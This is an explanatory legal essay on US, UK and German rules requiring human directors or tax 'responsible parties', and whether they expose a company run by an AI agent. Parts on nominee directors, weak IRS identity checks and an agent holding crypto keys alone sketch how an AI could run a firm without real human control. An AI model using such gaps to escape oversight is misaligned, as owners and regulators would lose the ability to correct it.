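# Rules that require a human director or responsible party, and whether they expose AI control of a company

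## Where the law asks a company to name a human being

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from its owners and workers. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and be sued in its own name, and it normally continues to exist when its owners change. Humans have always had to act for it, and company and tax law often require it to name some of them, such as a director, an officer or an individual on the application for a tax number. Lawmakers wrote these rules largely with human fraud, debt and tax evasion in mind. Now that an AI system can run a small business from day to day, the rules also matter because they determine where a human would have to be named even if software made every decision.

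Businesses of roughly this kind already exist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, and hires the employees. The shop opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own.

### Why software needs a company

Software cannot own a bank balance or owe a debt, because only humans and the organisations that legislators have put on a similar footing count as legal persons. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a person about as broadly as any statute does, listing trusts, estates, governments and committees, but not software. Property law treats a program as a thing that has an owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, applies that view even to AI that copies itself and earns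 its own money, and asks who should become the owner when nobody can trace the original one. An AI agent can click "accept" on a supplier's website, but the contract binds the person or company that uses the agent.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) gives some indirect confirmation. It would create a new type of company with an AI agent as its manager. Its drafters had to specify that "person" can mean an AI agent, and they did so only for references to the manager. Quinn reports that no legislator had introduced the bill as of mid-November 2026.

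Under existing law, an ordinary company can hold the money, the stock and the web domain and be the party to every contract, while the agent decides what the company does. Fagan expects firms to spin off automated routines into such entities, with detailed instructions in the charter or bylaws. Fagan's example is a newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects payment, and would keep running even if the record of its owners disappeared.

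Limited liability makes the shell even more useful. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders are not liable for a corporation's debts unless its charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. The legal treatise *Limited Liability Companies* gives a similar rule for the owners and managers of a limited liability company (LLC), a US form of business whose owners can arrange its management largely by contract. If an AI-run company fails, its creditors can usually collect only from the company's own assets.

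### Who is who

Lawyers call a living human being a natural person, to distinguish humans from companies and other legal persons. A corporation's stockholders own it, and its board of directors manages it or directs those who do. Directors are fiduciaries, who hold power for someone else's benefit. Officers, such as a president or treasurer, handle the daily business and sign documents.

Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports that most jurisdictions require both directors and officers to be natural persons. This is only partly true of Delaware, the US state where the most large companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, but its section on officers states no such requirement and leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or the board.

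An LLC does not need directors. Its owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint a manager, and another company can be a member or the manager.

A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever the register shows. The UK register has a similar category, the "person with significant control" (PSC). A nominee holds an official role on someone else's behalf, with little or no real control. The IRS, the US tax authority, uses "nominee" more narrowly, for a person with limited authority to act for an entity while it is being set up, and does not let nominees apply for a tax number.

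### An online shop run by an AI agent

In a hypothetical small online shop that sells desk lamps, an AI agent chooses the stock, sets the prices, writes to suppliers and deals with complaints. The founder paid for the software, switched it on, and has not looked at any of its decisions since. The founder needs a company for the shop and could form a Delaware corporation, a Delaware LLC or a UK company.

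A corporation's certificate must give the name and address of its incorporator, which under the Delaware Code can be either a person or a company. The certificate has to name directors only if the incorporator's powers end on filing. An LLC's certificate needs only the company's name, its registered office, and its registered agent, the local person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. An "authorized person" signs the LLC's certificate, and according to *Limited Liability Companies*, the signer need not be a member or manager. Under the Delaware Code, the signature counts as an oath, under penalty of perjury, that the stated facts are true to the best of the signer's knowledge, but the certificate contains so few facts that the oath covers very little. Someone who signs as an agent does not have to show proof of authority.

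Registered agents do most of the checking in Delaware. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Registered Agent Customer Entity Verification Requirements*, the agent must vet the identity of any customer who wants to form an entity, check it against federal sanctions lists, and repeat that check for existing clients at least every quarter. But the agent has to collect personal details for only one person, the "communications contact". For an LLC, this is a natural person authorized to receive the agent's messages, and the Delaware Code allows it to be an employee or a designated agent. The registered agent does not have to ask who the directors or members are. The lamp shop would thus need one reachable human to receive messages.

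The UK requires more at registration, when the applicant must give Companies House, the registrar of companies, a personal code for each director. Directors get the code by proving their identity through a government app, through online security questions or at a post office. An authorised accountant or solicitor can also do the check. The requirement took effect on 18 November 2025, and the twelve-month transition for existing companies has ended. Companies House deferred the check for corporate directors, which are companies that sit on other companies' boards.

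The Delaware corporation must next appoint at least one human director, but it does not give the state the director's name at that point. The LLC does not need a board. The UK company must also have at least one human director. The founder, as both director and PSC, would verify their identity once but supply the code separately for each role. A PSC has a 14-day window to send Companies House the code and a verification statement.

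The American versions of the shop need an Employer Identification Number (EIN) to file tax returns. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require the applicant to name a "responsible party", defined as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, and this must be a natural person. The applicant gives that person's name and US tax number, or writes "foreign" in place of the number if the person cannot get one. A principal officer signs the form for a corporation, and generally a member or officer who knows the company's affairs signs for an LLC. Giving false information can lead to penalties.

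The form asks for no evidence of control. The IRS's published internal guidance, which is partly redacted, describes one check, a pop-up that warns staff when records show that the responsible party has died. The warning does not block the number from being issued, and staff consult the manual on whether to go ahead. The shop's customers could not look up the responsible party, because tax return information is generally confidential. The UK has no equivalent of the form's responsible-party line. Its tax authority, HMRC, issues a reference number to the company after registration.

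JD Supra's *IRS Updates Instructions to Application* notes that banks and brokers mostly require an EIN from account applicants. The law firm Nossaman's alert *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019) adds that a new entity also needs one to start payroll. Under anti-money-laundering law, banks in both countries also do their own checks on the identity of the people behind a business customer. For the Delaware LLC, this may be the closest check anyone makes on the founder.

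After that, the shop has to maintain its company from year to year. A Delaware corporation files a report by 1 March with the names and addresses of all its directors and of the officer who signs. Under the Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter, an officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in the report commits perjury, and the Secretary of State may, but need not, demand the company's books and question witnesses. A Delaware LLC files no annual report and only pays a tax, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Corporate Annual Report and Franchise Tax Payments*. In the UK, Companies House will not accept the yearly confirmation statement unless every director has verified their identity, and a director who continues to act unverified after the deadline commits an offence.

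Each cell below gives the human name required, what that person states, and who checks it.

| Step | Delaware corporation | Delaware LLC | UK company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Incorporator (may be a company) and a contact person; states name and address; registered agent vets its customer | Signer and a contact person; signer swears the certificate is true; registered agent vets its customer | Every human director; states that they have verified; registrar requires the code |
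| Directors | At least one human; no statement to the state yet; no check | None | At least one human, plus any PSC; each states that they have verified; registrar requires the code |
| Tax number | Responsible party; application presents them as the controller; IRS asks for a tax number but no proof of control | Same as the corporation | No further name |
| Bank account | People behind the company; state who they are; bank checks | Same | Same |
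| Annual filing | All directors and the signing officer; signer vouches for the report; state may investigate | None | All directors; each states that they have verified; no filing without the codes |

### A name, a checked identity, control and liability

The table mixes different kinds of requirements. A rule can require a company to name a person, to have that person's identity checked, or to name the person who actually runs the company. It can also impose personal liability, so that a particular human has to pay or go to prison when the company does wrong. In a corner shop with one owner, the person named is also the one who runs the company and is liable for it, but this isn't true of every company.

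Suppose the founder's cousin agrees to be the sole director of the UK version of the lamp shop and never opens the accounts. The cousin's passport is genuine, so the register holds a true name and a checked identity. The check establishes that the cousin is who they claim to be. Companies House doesn't present it as doing more than that, and warns that impersonation can still happen. The check doesn't cover who sets the price of a lamp. The cousin controls nothing and the founder has stopped paying attention, so in practice the agent controls the company, and none of the forms has a line for an agent.

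The cousin took on a director's legal duties along with the title, but the founder might also be liable, despite not being registered as a director, if a court found that the cousin habitually followed the founder's instructions. The law would then call the founder a shadow director. A named director with full control, meanwhile, may owe less than one would expect. The Delaware Code lets a corporation's charter free its directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for merely careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Such a provision might protect a director who carelessly left everything to the agent, depending on how a court saw the neglect.

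The EIN rule is the odd one of the group, since its definition is about control while the form collects a name and a number. How much weight to put on that definition is one of the main points in dispute. The rival views are these:

- A human director is a person who must answer for the company however much of the work software does, which is close to the position of Freshfields.
- The US tax rule goes further than company law, because it calls for whoever really controls the entity and excludes nominees.
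- These rules produce only a signature, and a willing stranger can supply one.
- Someone can set up a company with no human in control of it at all, for instance an LLC that has lost its last member.
- The law should stop looking for a human manager who may not exist and register the AI manager openly, with a human or a conventional company as owner, as the Delaware draft would.
- Every company needs a human with real control, and a name on a form should not count as one.

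## The view that a human director is a person who must answer for the company

The cousin who became sole director of the lamp shop has never opened its accounts. Many company lawyers would call the cousin a bad director, but just as responsible for the shop as a diligent one. In their view, anyone who accepts the office takes on its legal duties, including the duty to pay attention. However much an AI agent decides, the human director can still be sued, fined or banned from running companies, and so has a good reason to find out what the agent is doing.

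Directors answer for their own conduct in managing the company or supervising whoever manages it, but they do not guarantee the company's debts.

### What the law asks of a director

The *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016), a template that US state legislatures can adopt as their own corporation law, sets these duties out in unusual detail. In the official comment, the drafters reject the idea that directors merely carry out the shareholders' wishes. A board can delegate most of the work, and in large companies it does, but the drafters write that directors "may not abdicate their responsibilities and avoid accountability simply by delegating authority". The board still has to oversee the people who do the work by choosing them carefully, judging whether they are capable, and getting reports on what they have done.

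On this reasoning, an AI agent that sets lamp prices is another delegate. The cousin would not need to approve each price, but would need to know roughly what the agent can and can't do, ask for reports, and investigate when something seems wrong.

Two of the Model Act's grounds for personal liability come close to describing a nominee. A director can be liable for a sustained failure to pay attention to the business, so never having looked is a poor defence. A director can also be liable for a decision made under the domination of another person who has a material interest in it. The cousin's obedience to the founder could therefore count against the cousin. Obedience to the agent fits that wording less well because software is not a legal person, so a claimant would probably have to argue inattention instead.

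The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records, or on information from its officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen outside experts. The list does not include software, but a court might treat an AI agent's output as part of the records, or as the work of the firm that supplied the agent. The Model Act's drafters allow reliance on a report only if the director has read it, heard it presented or otherwise become familiar with it, so a director who never opens the reports would get little protection.

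Continental European lawyers reach a similar position by listing the tasks that a board must keep. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, writes mainly about Swiss and German law, under which the board cannot delegate strategy, the main features of the company's organisation, or the monitoring of its managers. Directors may be at fault if they use AI too early or for an unsuitable job, if they choose, install, instruct or monitor it badly, or if they delegate one of the board's reserved tasks to it. In Jung's example, a Swiss company's new personnel software fails to pay an employee's private health insurance contributions, and the insurer refuses to cover the employee's treatment. The employee can claim the cost from the responsible directors personally if the employee proves the loss and the directors' fault.

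In the UK, the general duties of directors apply to everyone on the board. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* extended them to shadow directors as far as they can sensibly apply, so the founder might owe them too. Courts can disqualify people from acting as directors. According to Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a plan for its current reforms, the registrar has been able since March 2024 to reject filings that appoint a disqualified person to an existing company, and since October 2024 to issue financial penalties for certain offences. Disqualification is the sanction that best supports the case for human directors, because the ban still applies when the person moves to another company. Someone who only loses the use of a company or an AI agent can form a new company or start another copy of the agent.

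The weak point is enforcement. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. If the founder is the lamp shop's only shareholder and has stopped paying attention, nobody is likely to sue the cousin while the business is running. The cousin faces more risk if the company fails and a liquidator takes over its claims, or if the state prosecutes. Under the Model Act, a claimant who wants damages must also prove that the director's conduct caused the harm, and the corporation's articles can shield directors from some claims, much as a Delaware charter can. Nothing in these statutes excuses directors who sign without deciding, though how courts treat them is a separate question.

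### How many of the directors must be human

Lawmakers who agree that a human should be accountable have disagreed about how many human directors a board needs. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law applies a strict rule to all board members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The Model Business Corporation Act sets the same requirement with the phrase "one or more individuals". The American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) reports that thirty-three jurisdictions have adopted all or substantially all of the Act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Number and election of directors* uses the same phrase and adds that a corporation with three or more shareholders needs at least three directors, unless its articles provide otherwise. The Maine Legislature defines an individual as a natural person but also includes the estate of a dead person.

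These rules apply only where there is a board, and American law lets some corporations operate without one. The Model Act allows this if every shareholder agrees. In Delaware, the certificate of incorporation can transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons". Under the Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders* (2020), the owners of a close corporation, a type meant for small groups of stockholders, can run it themselves, but they then bear all the liabilities of directors. That provision makes the people who run the company answer for it, as defenders of the human director want. It doesn't guarantee that a human will be responsible, though, because a stockholder can be another company.

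The UK's former business department, BEIS, compared national rules in *Exceptions to prohibition of corporate directors set out in the SBEE Act* (2022), its assessment of the costs and benefits of restricting corporate directors. Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan, Sweden, Ireland and Singapore allow only human directors. France and Spain let a company be a director but require it to have a permanent human representative. BEIS classes France among the countries where a natural person is accountable. Spain's rules are more explicit, making the company and its representative both liable for the whole loss if the company breaches its duties as a director.

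| Place | Can a company be a director? | Which humans the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | No | Every director |
| Germany | No | Every member of the management board |
| France | Yes | A permanent representative for each company on the board |
| Spain | Yes | A permanent representative for each company, liable jointly with it |
| Hong Kong (private companies) | Yes, outside listed groups | At least one director |
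| UK now | Yes | At least one director |
| UK under the planned restriction | Only a UK entity whose own directors are all human | At least one director, plus every director of the corporate director |

The French and Spanish rules may do nearly as much for accountability as an outright ban, since each board seat has an identifiable human behind it. An all-human board doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. BEIS notes that in Singapore, where every director must be human, a director appointed by a corporate shareholder will often follow that shareholder's instructions.

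None of these systems lets a company appoint the software itself. Jung concludes that such an appointment would be void even in countries that accept corporate directors, because no legal system yet recognises AI as a person of any kind. A Hong Kong investment firm announced about a decade ago that it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board, but Vital was only an observer, and Jung calls the announcement a publicity stunt.

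### The UK's unfinished ban

Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a UK company to have at least one human director but lets other companies fill the remaining seats on the board. Ministers have been trying to tighten this rule since July 2013, when the government asked in *Transparency & Trust* whether to ban corporate directors altogether.

Their main concern was crime. Investigators who look up a company's directors and find another company have to start again with that company, which may be overseas. BEIS cites an estimate from the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, that corporate directors "probably" featured in about a quarter of its cases. In March 2020 only around 1% of UK companies and limited liability partnerships had a corporate director or member. Some of the gap may arise because the Serious Fraud Office picks complicated cases, and complicated businesses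 are more likely to have corporate directors for innocent reasons too. BEIS did not put a money value on the crime that a restriction would prevent.

In *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform* (2020), BEIS also warned that corporate directors can weaken the way companies are run "by preventing individual accountability", which is close to the argument that company lawyers make about AI.

Parliament passed the ban in section 87 of the 2015 Act, which would insert a new section 156A into the Companies Act. Under that section:

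- Only a natural person could be appointed as a director, and any other appointment would be void.
- The company, the would-be corporate director and any officer at fault would commit an offence, punishable by a fine.
- A company that went on acting as a director anyway would keep whatever liability came with doing so.

Existing corporate directors would lose their seats after a twelve-month transition period. A later amendment, in *Existing director who is not a natural person* (2024), makes clear that they too would remain liable if they continued to act. Section 87 would also repeal section 155, but any exceptions to the ban would still have to require at least one human director.

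The exceptions were the hardest part to settle because businesses had ordinary reasons for using corporate directors. A parent company might want to send a tax specialist to one meeting of its subsidiary and an engineer to the next, or avoid filing new forms whenever an employee changed jobs. In November 2014 the department, then called BIS, published *Scope of exceptions to the prohibition of corporate directors*, which discussed exempting particular types of company, including listed companies, charities and pension trustees. Respondents suggested seven more categories. Officials worried that the list would keep growing, and in March 2015 they instead proposed a general principle that a company could be a director if all its own directors were human and listed on a public register. Of 58 respondents, 45 thought this struck the right balance.

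The ban still did not take effect. *Small Business Act* (2015), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives October 2016 as the expected start date and reports that the government then postponed the ban indefinitely. *Prohibition on corporate directors*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes several delays and a plan by Companies House to work on the ban in 2018–19.

In December 2020 the government consulted again. It kept the principle of all-human boards but replaced the public register with identity checks by Companies House. It also proposed to prevent chains of corporate directors. If company C had company D as a director, D could not have a corporate director of its own, and C could not be a director of any other company. The government proposed to admit overseas companies on the same terms but later decided to exclude them. Companies House holds little information about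 foreign companies, and BEIS called them "particularly opaque".

Eleven years after Parliament passed the ban, ministers have brought only one piece of it into force, so section 155 still applies. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* activated the power to make exceptions from 4 March 2024, but not the prohibition itself. Companies House's reform plan, updated in August 2026, describes the coming restriction but gives no date. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* (2026), a law firm's summary updated in September, lists the timing as unclear.

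The unused law may still have had some effect. BEIS counted 47,200 corporate appointments to UK company boards in June 2013 and 36,700 in March 2020, a fall of more than a fifth. Two law firms and an academic told the department that companies seemed to be preparing for the ban, but few respondents answered that question and none had hard evidence.

### One human on a board of companies

Under the current UK rule, the founder of the lamp shop could appoint the cousin and four companies as directors. The board would comply with section 155, which governs who sits on the board but not how the board decides. The section doesn't give the human director a veto or a casting vote, require them to attend meetings, or reserve any decision for them. Those matters depend mostly on the company's articles, and under an ordinary majority rule the four companies could outvote the cousin every time.

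Each of the four companies, if it is a UK company, also needs a human director, but section 155 doesn't prevent the cousin from filling all of those posts. The companies don't have to name a permanent representative, as they would in France. In practice, an AI agent could determine how all four voted while the cousin was the only human listed on any of the boards.

The cousin could probably exert the most pressure by resigning. Without a human director, the company would breach section 155, and the government could direct it to appoint one. But the company could cure the breach by appointing another willing relative.

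A defender of the rule would reply that it is meant to ensure that at least one person has a director's duties, not to give that person control, and that a director who loses a vote still has those duties. The cousin could object in writing, ask for the accounts or report a crime. This is a fair reading of section 155, but it leaves the human director weaker than the word "director" suggests. A director whom the others can always outvote is less able to prevent harm, and it may be harder to prove in court that the director's failings caused it.

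Delaware's rule is stronger because every director must be human, so at least one human has to vote for anything the board approves. That human may vote without thinking, and the board may never see most of the company's decisions, but software or a shell company cannot cast the vote. The planned UK restriction would fall in between. A board could still have one human and four companies, but each of those companies would need an all-human board with verified identities.

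Limited liability partnerships, a UK business form that protects its members from most of its debts, would remain a larger gap. BEIS reports that they do not need any human members, and around 21,000 had corporate members in March 2020. The government does not plan to apply the same restriction to these partnerships, because investors often use companies to invest in them. It would instead require each corporate member to name a director or manager with a verified identity.

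### The German debate over an AI director

German scholars have asked more directly whether the law should keep requiring human directors. Section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act requires every member of the management board, which runs the company, to be a natural person. Section 6(2) of the law on the GmbH, the usual form of private company, applies the same rule to managing directors. A University of Münster research project, *Corporate law between anthropocentrism and self-driving corporation*, starts from the hypothesis that legislators deliberately reserved these posts for humans, and examines what could still justify that choice.

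The obvious reason to require a human director is that an AI can't be held personally accountable. The law could require insurance or a compensation fund to cover an AI director's liabilities, but that can't replace disqualification or prison. An AI with no wealth or career to lose would lack the ordinary reasons to fear these penalties.

Karl Döding, a research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, wrote a dissertation on what would have to change if an AI joined a management board. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) summarises it. Döding calls such a board member a *Leitungsagent*, or "AI director", a system with authority to give human employees binding instructions. German law does not allow this now, but Döding expects pressure to change it if other countries allow AI directors, because companies can choose where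 to incorporate.

Döding finds that an AI director would move the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to whoever controls the technology, rather than resolve it as some people hope. A controlling shareholder could gain more power over the minority, and somebody would still have to decide what goals to give the AI and who should pay when it malfunctions. Döding also concludes that the tools company law now uses to steer directors are not suited to guiding an AI's decisions, and that lawmakers might do better to look at how developers build and train the systems. Jung also doubts that AI is free of conflicts of interest, because the managers who choose and program it can build in their own.

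These findings give a reason to keep AI systems off boards, but they are weaker evidence that the humans already there will keep control. The Münster project is considering a compromise in which a company's charter could allow an AI to join the board alongside human directors. It is also exploring whether a board's duty to promote the company's welfare might sometimes require it to use AI, where AI produces results as reliable as human work but more quickly and cheaply. Jung agrees that directors would have to use AI if it became standard good practice, but insists that a human must make the final business decision.

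It is not clear how much that final decision would involve. The Münster researchers' working hypothesis is that directors would not need to understand how an AI reached its proposal, only to check the proposal against their own experience and business sense. This is roughly how boards treat advice from human experts. But if the agent is usually right, a conscientious director might approve almost everything it proposes, and an outsider would find it hard to distinguish that director from the cousin who signs whatever arrives. The two would differ in whether they had chosen the system carefully, kept watching it, and were able to refuse its proposals.

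## The view that the US tax rule identifies whoever really controls a company

A director can hold the office without running the company. The IRS tries to get around this by saying that the "responsible party" on an EIN application must be the human who really controls the entity and its money. If the cousin were the lamp shop's sole director and signed whatever arrived, a company register could accurately list the cousin as director, but a tax application that named the cousin as responsible party would probably be wrong, because the founder still owns the shop and can dismiss the cousin at any time.

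As written, the tax rule is stricter than the rule on directors. It also covers more companies, since an LLC doesn't need a director but usually needs an EIN.

### What the definition requires

The current IRS instructions for Form SS-4, the EIN application, dated December 2025, define the responsible party as someone who "ultimately owns or controls the entity" or has "ultimate effective control" of it. "Ultimately" means that the applicant must look past any intermediate companies to whoever is at the end of the chain. Either ownership or control is enough, so an owner who leaves the management to others could qualify, and so could a manager who owns nothing.

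The next sentence adds that the person should have "a level of control over, or entitlement to, the funds or assets" of the entity that, "as a practical matter", lets them direct the entity and decide where its money goes. A title alone therefore counts for little. The person may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", so a founder who directs the company through a compliant relative still qualifies.

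Someone with a right to an entity's money but no power to direct it is not its responsible party. The IRS guidance page *Responsible parties and nominees* gives the example of a child who is due to benefit from an entity's property but has no authority over it. Someone who only funds the entity does not qualify either. The page also excludes nominees, a term the IRS uses narrowly for those who only help to form an entity and have "little or no control" over its assets.

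Every applicant except a government body must also name an individual human as its responsible party. Government bodies can give an agency's own EIN instead, presumably because no individual owns or controls a government department in the relevant sense. The instructions do not mention AI, but an AI agent would fail this test however much of the company it controlled.

The rule depends partly on job titles. If a corporation's shares trade on a public exchange, the instructions make its principal officer the responsible party. The guidance page says that for corporations in general it is "usually" the principal officer, and that an entity with several qualifying people can choose which one to list. This is a sensible way to deal with a large company that no single person controls. But it means that the IRS falls back on an office-holder when it is hard to tell who controls a company, which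 may also be the case when an AI runs it.

### How the IRS arrived at this rule

Until 2010, the application for an Employer Identification Number asked for the "principal officer, general partner, grantor, owner, or trustor", and some applicants named nominees. According to the IRS's *Change in Application for Employer Identification Number*, the agency switched to "responsible party" in January 2010 to identify the right people. In *Correcting Business Information Where a Nominee Was Used*, the IRS acknowledges that nominees had left incorrect information in its records and asks the affected entities to write in with the true name.

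An older version of the guidance page, the IRS's *Responsible Parties and Nominees*, says the agency was concerned about nominees because they prevented it from learning who owned entities. The agency had also found that nominees helped entities and their owners avoid complying with tax law, and it promised to keep taking enforcement action. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, a summary for local applicants, says a nominee can never be the responsible party and cannot sign the form.

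The 2010 definition still allowed one company to be the responsible party for another. Someone who looked up the controller could find a second company, and then a third, the same problem British investigators had with corporate directors. In December 2017 the IRS revised the form and its instructions to require that the responsible party be an individual. In *IRS Aims to Reduce Confusion over Employer Identification Number Applications*, the law firm Harris Beach calls the new definition the most noteworthy revision. Two months later the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, published *Actions Are Needed to Reduce the Risk of Fraudulent Use* (2018), which recommended stopping applicants from naming another business.

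The IRS took longer to update the online application. In March 2019, it announced that from 13 May entities could no longer use their own EINs to obtain more, citing security and transparency (IRS, 2019). Nossaman warned clients that the change could seriously delay new entities, especially those set up by people outside the US.

Control can also change hands after the application. An entity with an EIN must report a new responsible party on Form 8822-B within 60 days. This requirement comes from a Treasury regulation. J. J. Keller's *Updating of Employer Identification Numbers* traces the authority for that regulation to section 6109(c) of the tax code, which lets the Treasury require whatever information it needs to assign a number.

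Many entities seem not to have complied. The trade publication CPA Practice Advisor reported that the IRS often found its responsible-party data outdated or incorrect, and planned to write to about 100,000 EIN holders. The agency wanted to know whom to contact about suspected identity theft, which is a more modest aim than finding out who runs each company. The lamp shop's founder could tell the IRS, or at least find out, whether a suspicious tax return was genuine, even after a year without making a business decision.

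### How an application works

The IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in the 2024 fiscal year, about 87% of them online, according to TIGTA's *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025). An online applicant answers questions about the entity, gives the responsible party's name and tax number, and receives an EIN immediately. The tax number must be a Social Security number or, for people who can't get one, an individual taxpayer identification number issued by the IRS.

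The instructions list who should sign a paper application "when required", but the IRS seldom requires a signature, so the responsible party may never sign anything. *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), the IRS staff manual, says the agency has waived the signature since March 2000 and tells staff to ask for one only if the applicant wants somebody else to receive the number.

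A "third-party designee", often an accountant or a firm that forms companies, can answer questions about the application and receive the new EIN, but this authority ends when the IRS releases the number. The applicant must authorise the designee with a handwritten signature, and the IRS mails the confirmation notice to the applicant. These rules protect the applicant's tax information but do little to establish whether the applicant named the right responsible party.

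The online system won't accept "foreign" in place of a tax number, so a founder abroad who can't get one would have to apply for the Delaware lamp shop's EIN by fax or post. Entities formed outside the US can also apply by telephone. The IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2025) tells staff to ask these callers for their name, address, date of birth and position in the entity, and to end the call if someone is telling the caller what to answer. But if the caller has no US tax number, staff have no record to check the answers against, so they rely largely on what the caller tells them.

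The main published checks are these:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Responsible party's name against their tax number | A name and number that don't belong together |
| Date of death | A responsible party who is dead, according to official records |
| Business name and state | A company that may already have an EIN |
| One EIN per responsible party per business day | The same person named for several entities at once |

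The online system does not issue a number if it finds a date of death for the responsible party, but staff who handle other applications get only the pop-up warning. Under the manual, they should reject the application and, if the responsible party is alive, have that person first correct the record with the Social Security Administration.

None of these checks compares the responsible party with the company's ownership records or with the people who can sign for its bank account. The IRS has redacted parts of the manual, so it may contain other checks. But the published instructions suggest that staff don't look into who controls a company. Staff ask for proof that a company is registered with its state only when they have a specific reason, such as a possible duplicate. They are not allowed to treat a series of applications from one person as frivolous if each is complete and makes sense.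 They can even issue an EIN to a child if a parent or guardian also supplies their own tax number.

### What the auditors found

TIGTA's 2025 audit gives reason to doubt even the identity checks. Federal agencies grade their online services on how thoroughly they verify a user's identity, and in December 2024 the IRS again gave the EIN system the lowest of three grades. At that level, an agency doesn't have to link the applicant to a specific real person. A matching name and tax number show that such a person exists, but not that the person filled in the form or knows about it. They also don't show whether a human or an AI agent answered the questions.

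The IRS defended the grade by saying that it knew of no fraud and had other controls. TIGTA replied that applicants were getting past some of those controls, and that its investigators had uncovered a scheme to obtain EINs solely to claim pandemic tax credits. The investigators helped stop $3.5 billion in potential payments. The IRS agreed to raise the grade only if its annual evaluation supports the change.

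The auditors found more than 126,000 EINs, issued between June 2019 and December 2023, with another EIN recorded as the responsible party, although the rule requires a human. These were well under 1% of the EINs issued in that time, but this requirement should be the easiest part to enforce, because a clerk can see whether an application gives a company's number or a person's. In the sample the IRS reviewed, its own employees had entered all of these records after receiving a form or tax return, and managers blamed conflicting instructions. The IRS promised to fix the instructions, but its 2026 manual still includes a note about foreign corporations "that are the responsible party of a domestic entity", which the individual-only rule should have made impossible.

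Staff had also entered dead people. The auditors found 1,545 EINs that the IRS issued when the taxpayer's account already showed a date of death.

The auditors' finding most relevant to control is that people used nine Social Security numbers to apply for 10,271 EINs over six years, an average of more than 1,100 entities per number. Some people do control many companies, such as property developers who put each building in its own LLC. But the auditors flagged the applications under these nine numbers as potential waste and abuse, and the IRS blocked all nine from further online applications in September 2024.

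The daily limit might not have caught them. One EIN per business day allows roughly 250 a year, and these numbers averaged about 190. The online system has also failed to enforce the limit consistently. The auditors found 8,206 EINs that it had issued to the same responsible party on the same day, and the IRS expects to finish a programming fix in January 2027. The IRS also told the auditors that it would raise the limit to ten a day in October 2025, because a growing business may need a separate entity in each state, but the instructions and manual published since then still give the limit as one.

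Defenders of the rule can point out that a recorded name is useful to investigators even when it is wrong. Since June 2018, the IRS has searched its business records for other entities that name the responsible parties listed for suspicious EINs. After the 2018 audit, it reviewed 20,609 entities linked in this way, and about 2% met its criteria for fabricated businesses. That is a small share, but the IRS would have had fewer links to follow without a human name on each record.

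The auditors counted responsible parties who were dead, duplicated or not human. They did not test how many of the living humans on file controlled their companies, so their figures don't measure how often the listed party is the real controller. The penalties for false information are also vague. The instructions give no amounts, and on its guidance page the IRS simply tells an entity that listed a nominee to correct the record. Naming the true controller also doesn't settle who must pay if the company fails to hand over its payroll taxes, which depends on a separate test for a "responsible person".

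### Who controls the lamp shop

The founder of the lamp shop owns all of it but has not looked at any of the AI agent's decisions. If nobody directs the shop's money from day to day, the definition allows at least three answers as to whose name belongs on the form.

One possible answer is the founder. The second sentence of the definition depends on what a person's position enables them to do, and the founder, as owner, could switch off the agent, take over the bank account or close the shop. This seems to be the most natural reading, and under it almost any AI-run company with a living owner could answer the form truthfully. But the answer would be the same whether the founder approved every order or no longer paid any attention to the shop, so an honest application would not reveal that an AI was running the company.

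The power to switch off the AI would not be enough by itself. The model supplier or the web host could cut off the shop's access, but neither would gain control over its money. The test is whether a human can redirect the funds, which may depend on where they are held. A founder who has lost every password can still go to the bank with a passport and proof of ownership. But if the agent holds the funds in a cryptocurrency wallet and nobody else has the keys, the founder owns the company but may be unable to direct its money "as a practical matter".

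The form could instead name the person with signing power. Suppose the shop is a corporation, and the cousin is its president and can sign for the bank account. The cousin could empty the account, and the IRS usually expects a corporation to name its principal officer. If the founder and the cousin both qualify, the corporation can choose the cousin. The tax rule then identifies much the same person as the rule on directors, and has the same weakness, because the cousin may never use that power.

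The ban on nominees only partly solves this. The IRS describes nominees as people who help while an entity is being formed, so the ban may not cover a cousin who stays for decades, even one who has promised never to touch the account and would ordinarily be called a nominee. The better objection to naming the cousin is that someone who must always obey the founder doesn't have *ultimate* control. There is less room for argument with a single-member LLC, because under the manual it has only one possible responsible party, which in the shop's case would be the founder.

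The remaining possibility is that nobody qualifies. This is the result if control means actually making the decisions, since only the agent does that and the agent isn't an individual. It could also be the result on the more natural reading, if no human could redirect the money any longer. The founder's death would not usually lead to this, because an executor would normally take over the founder's shares and could be named instead.

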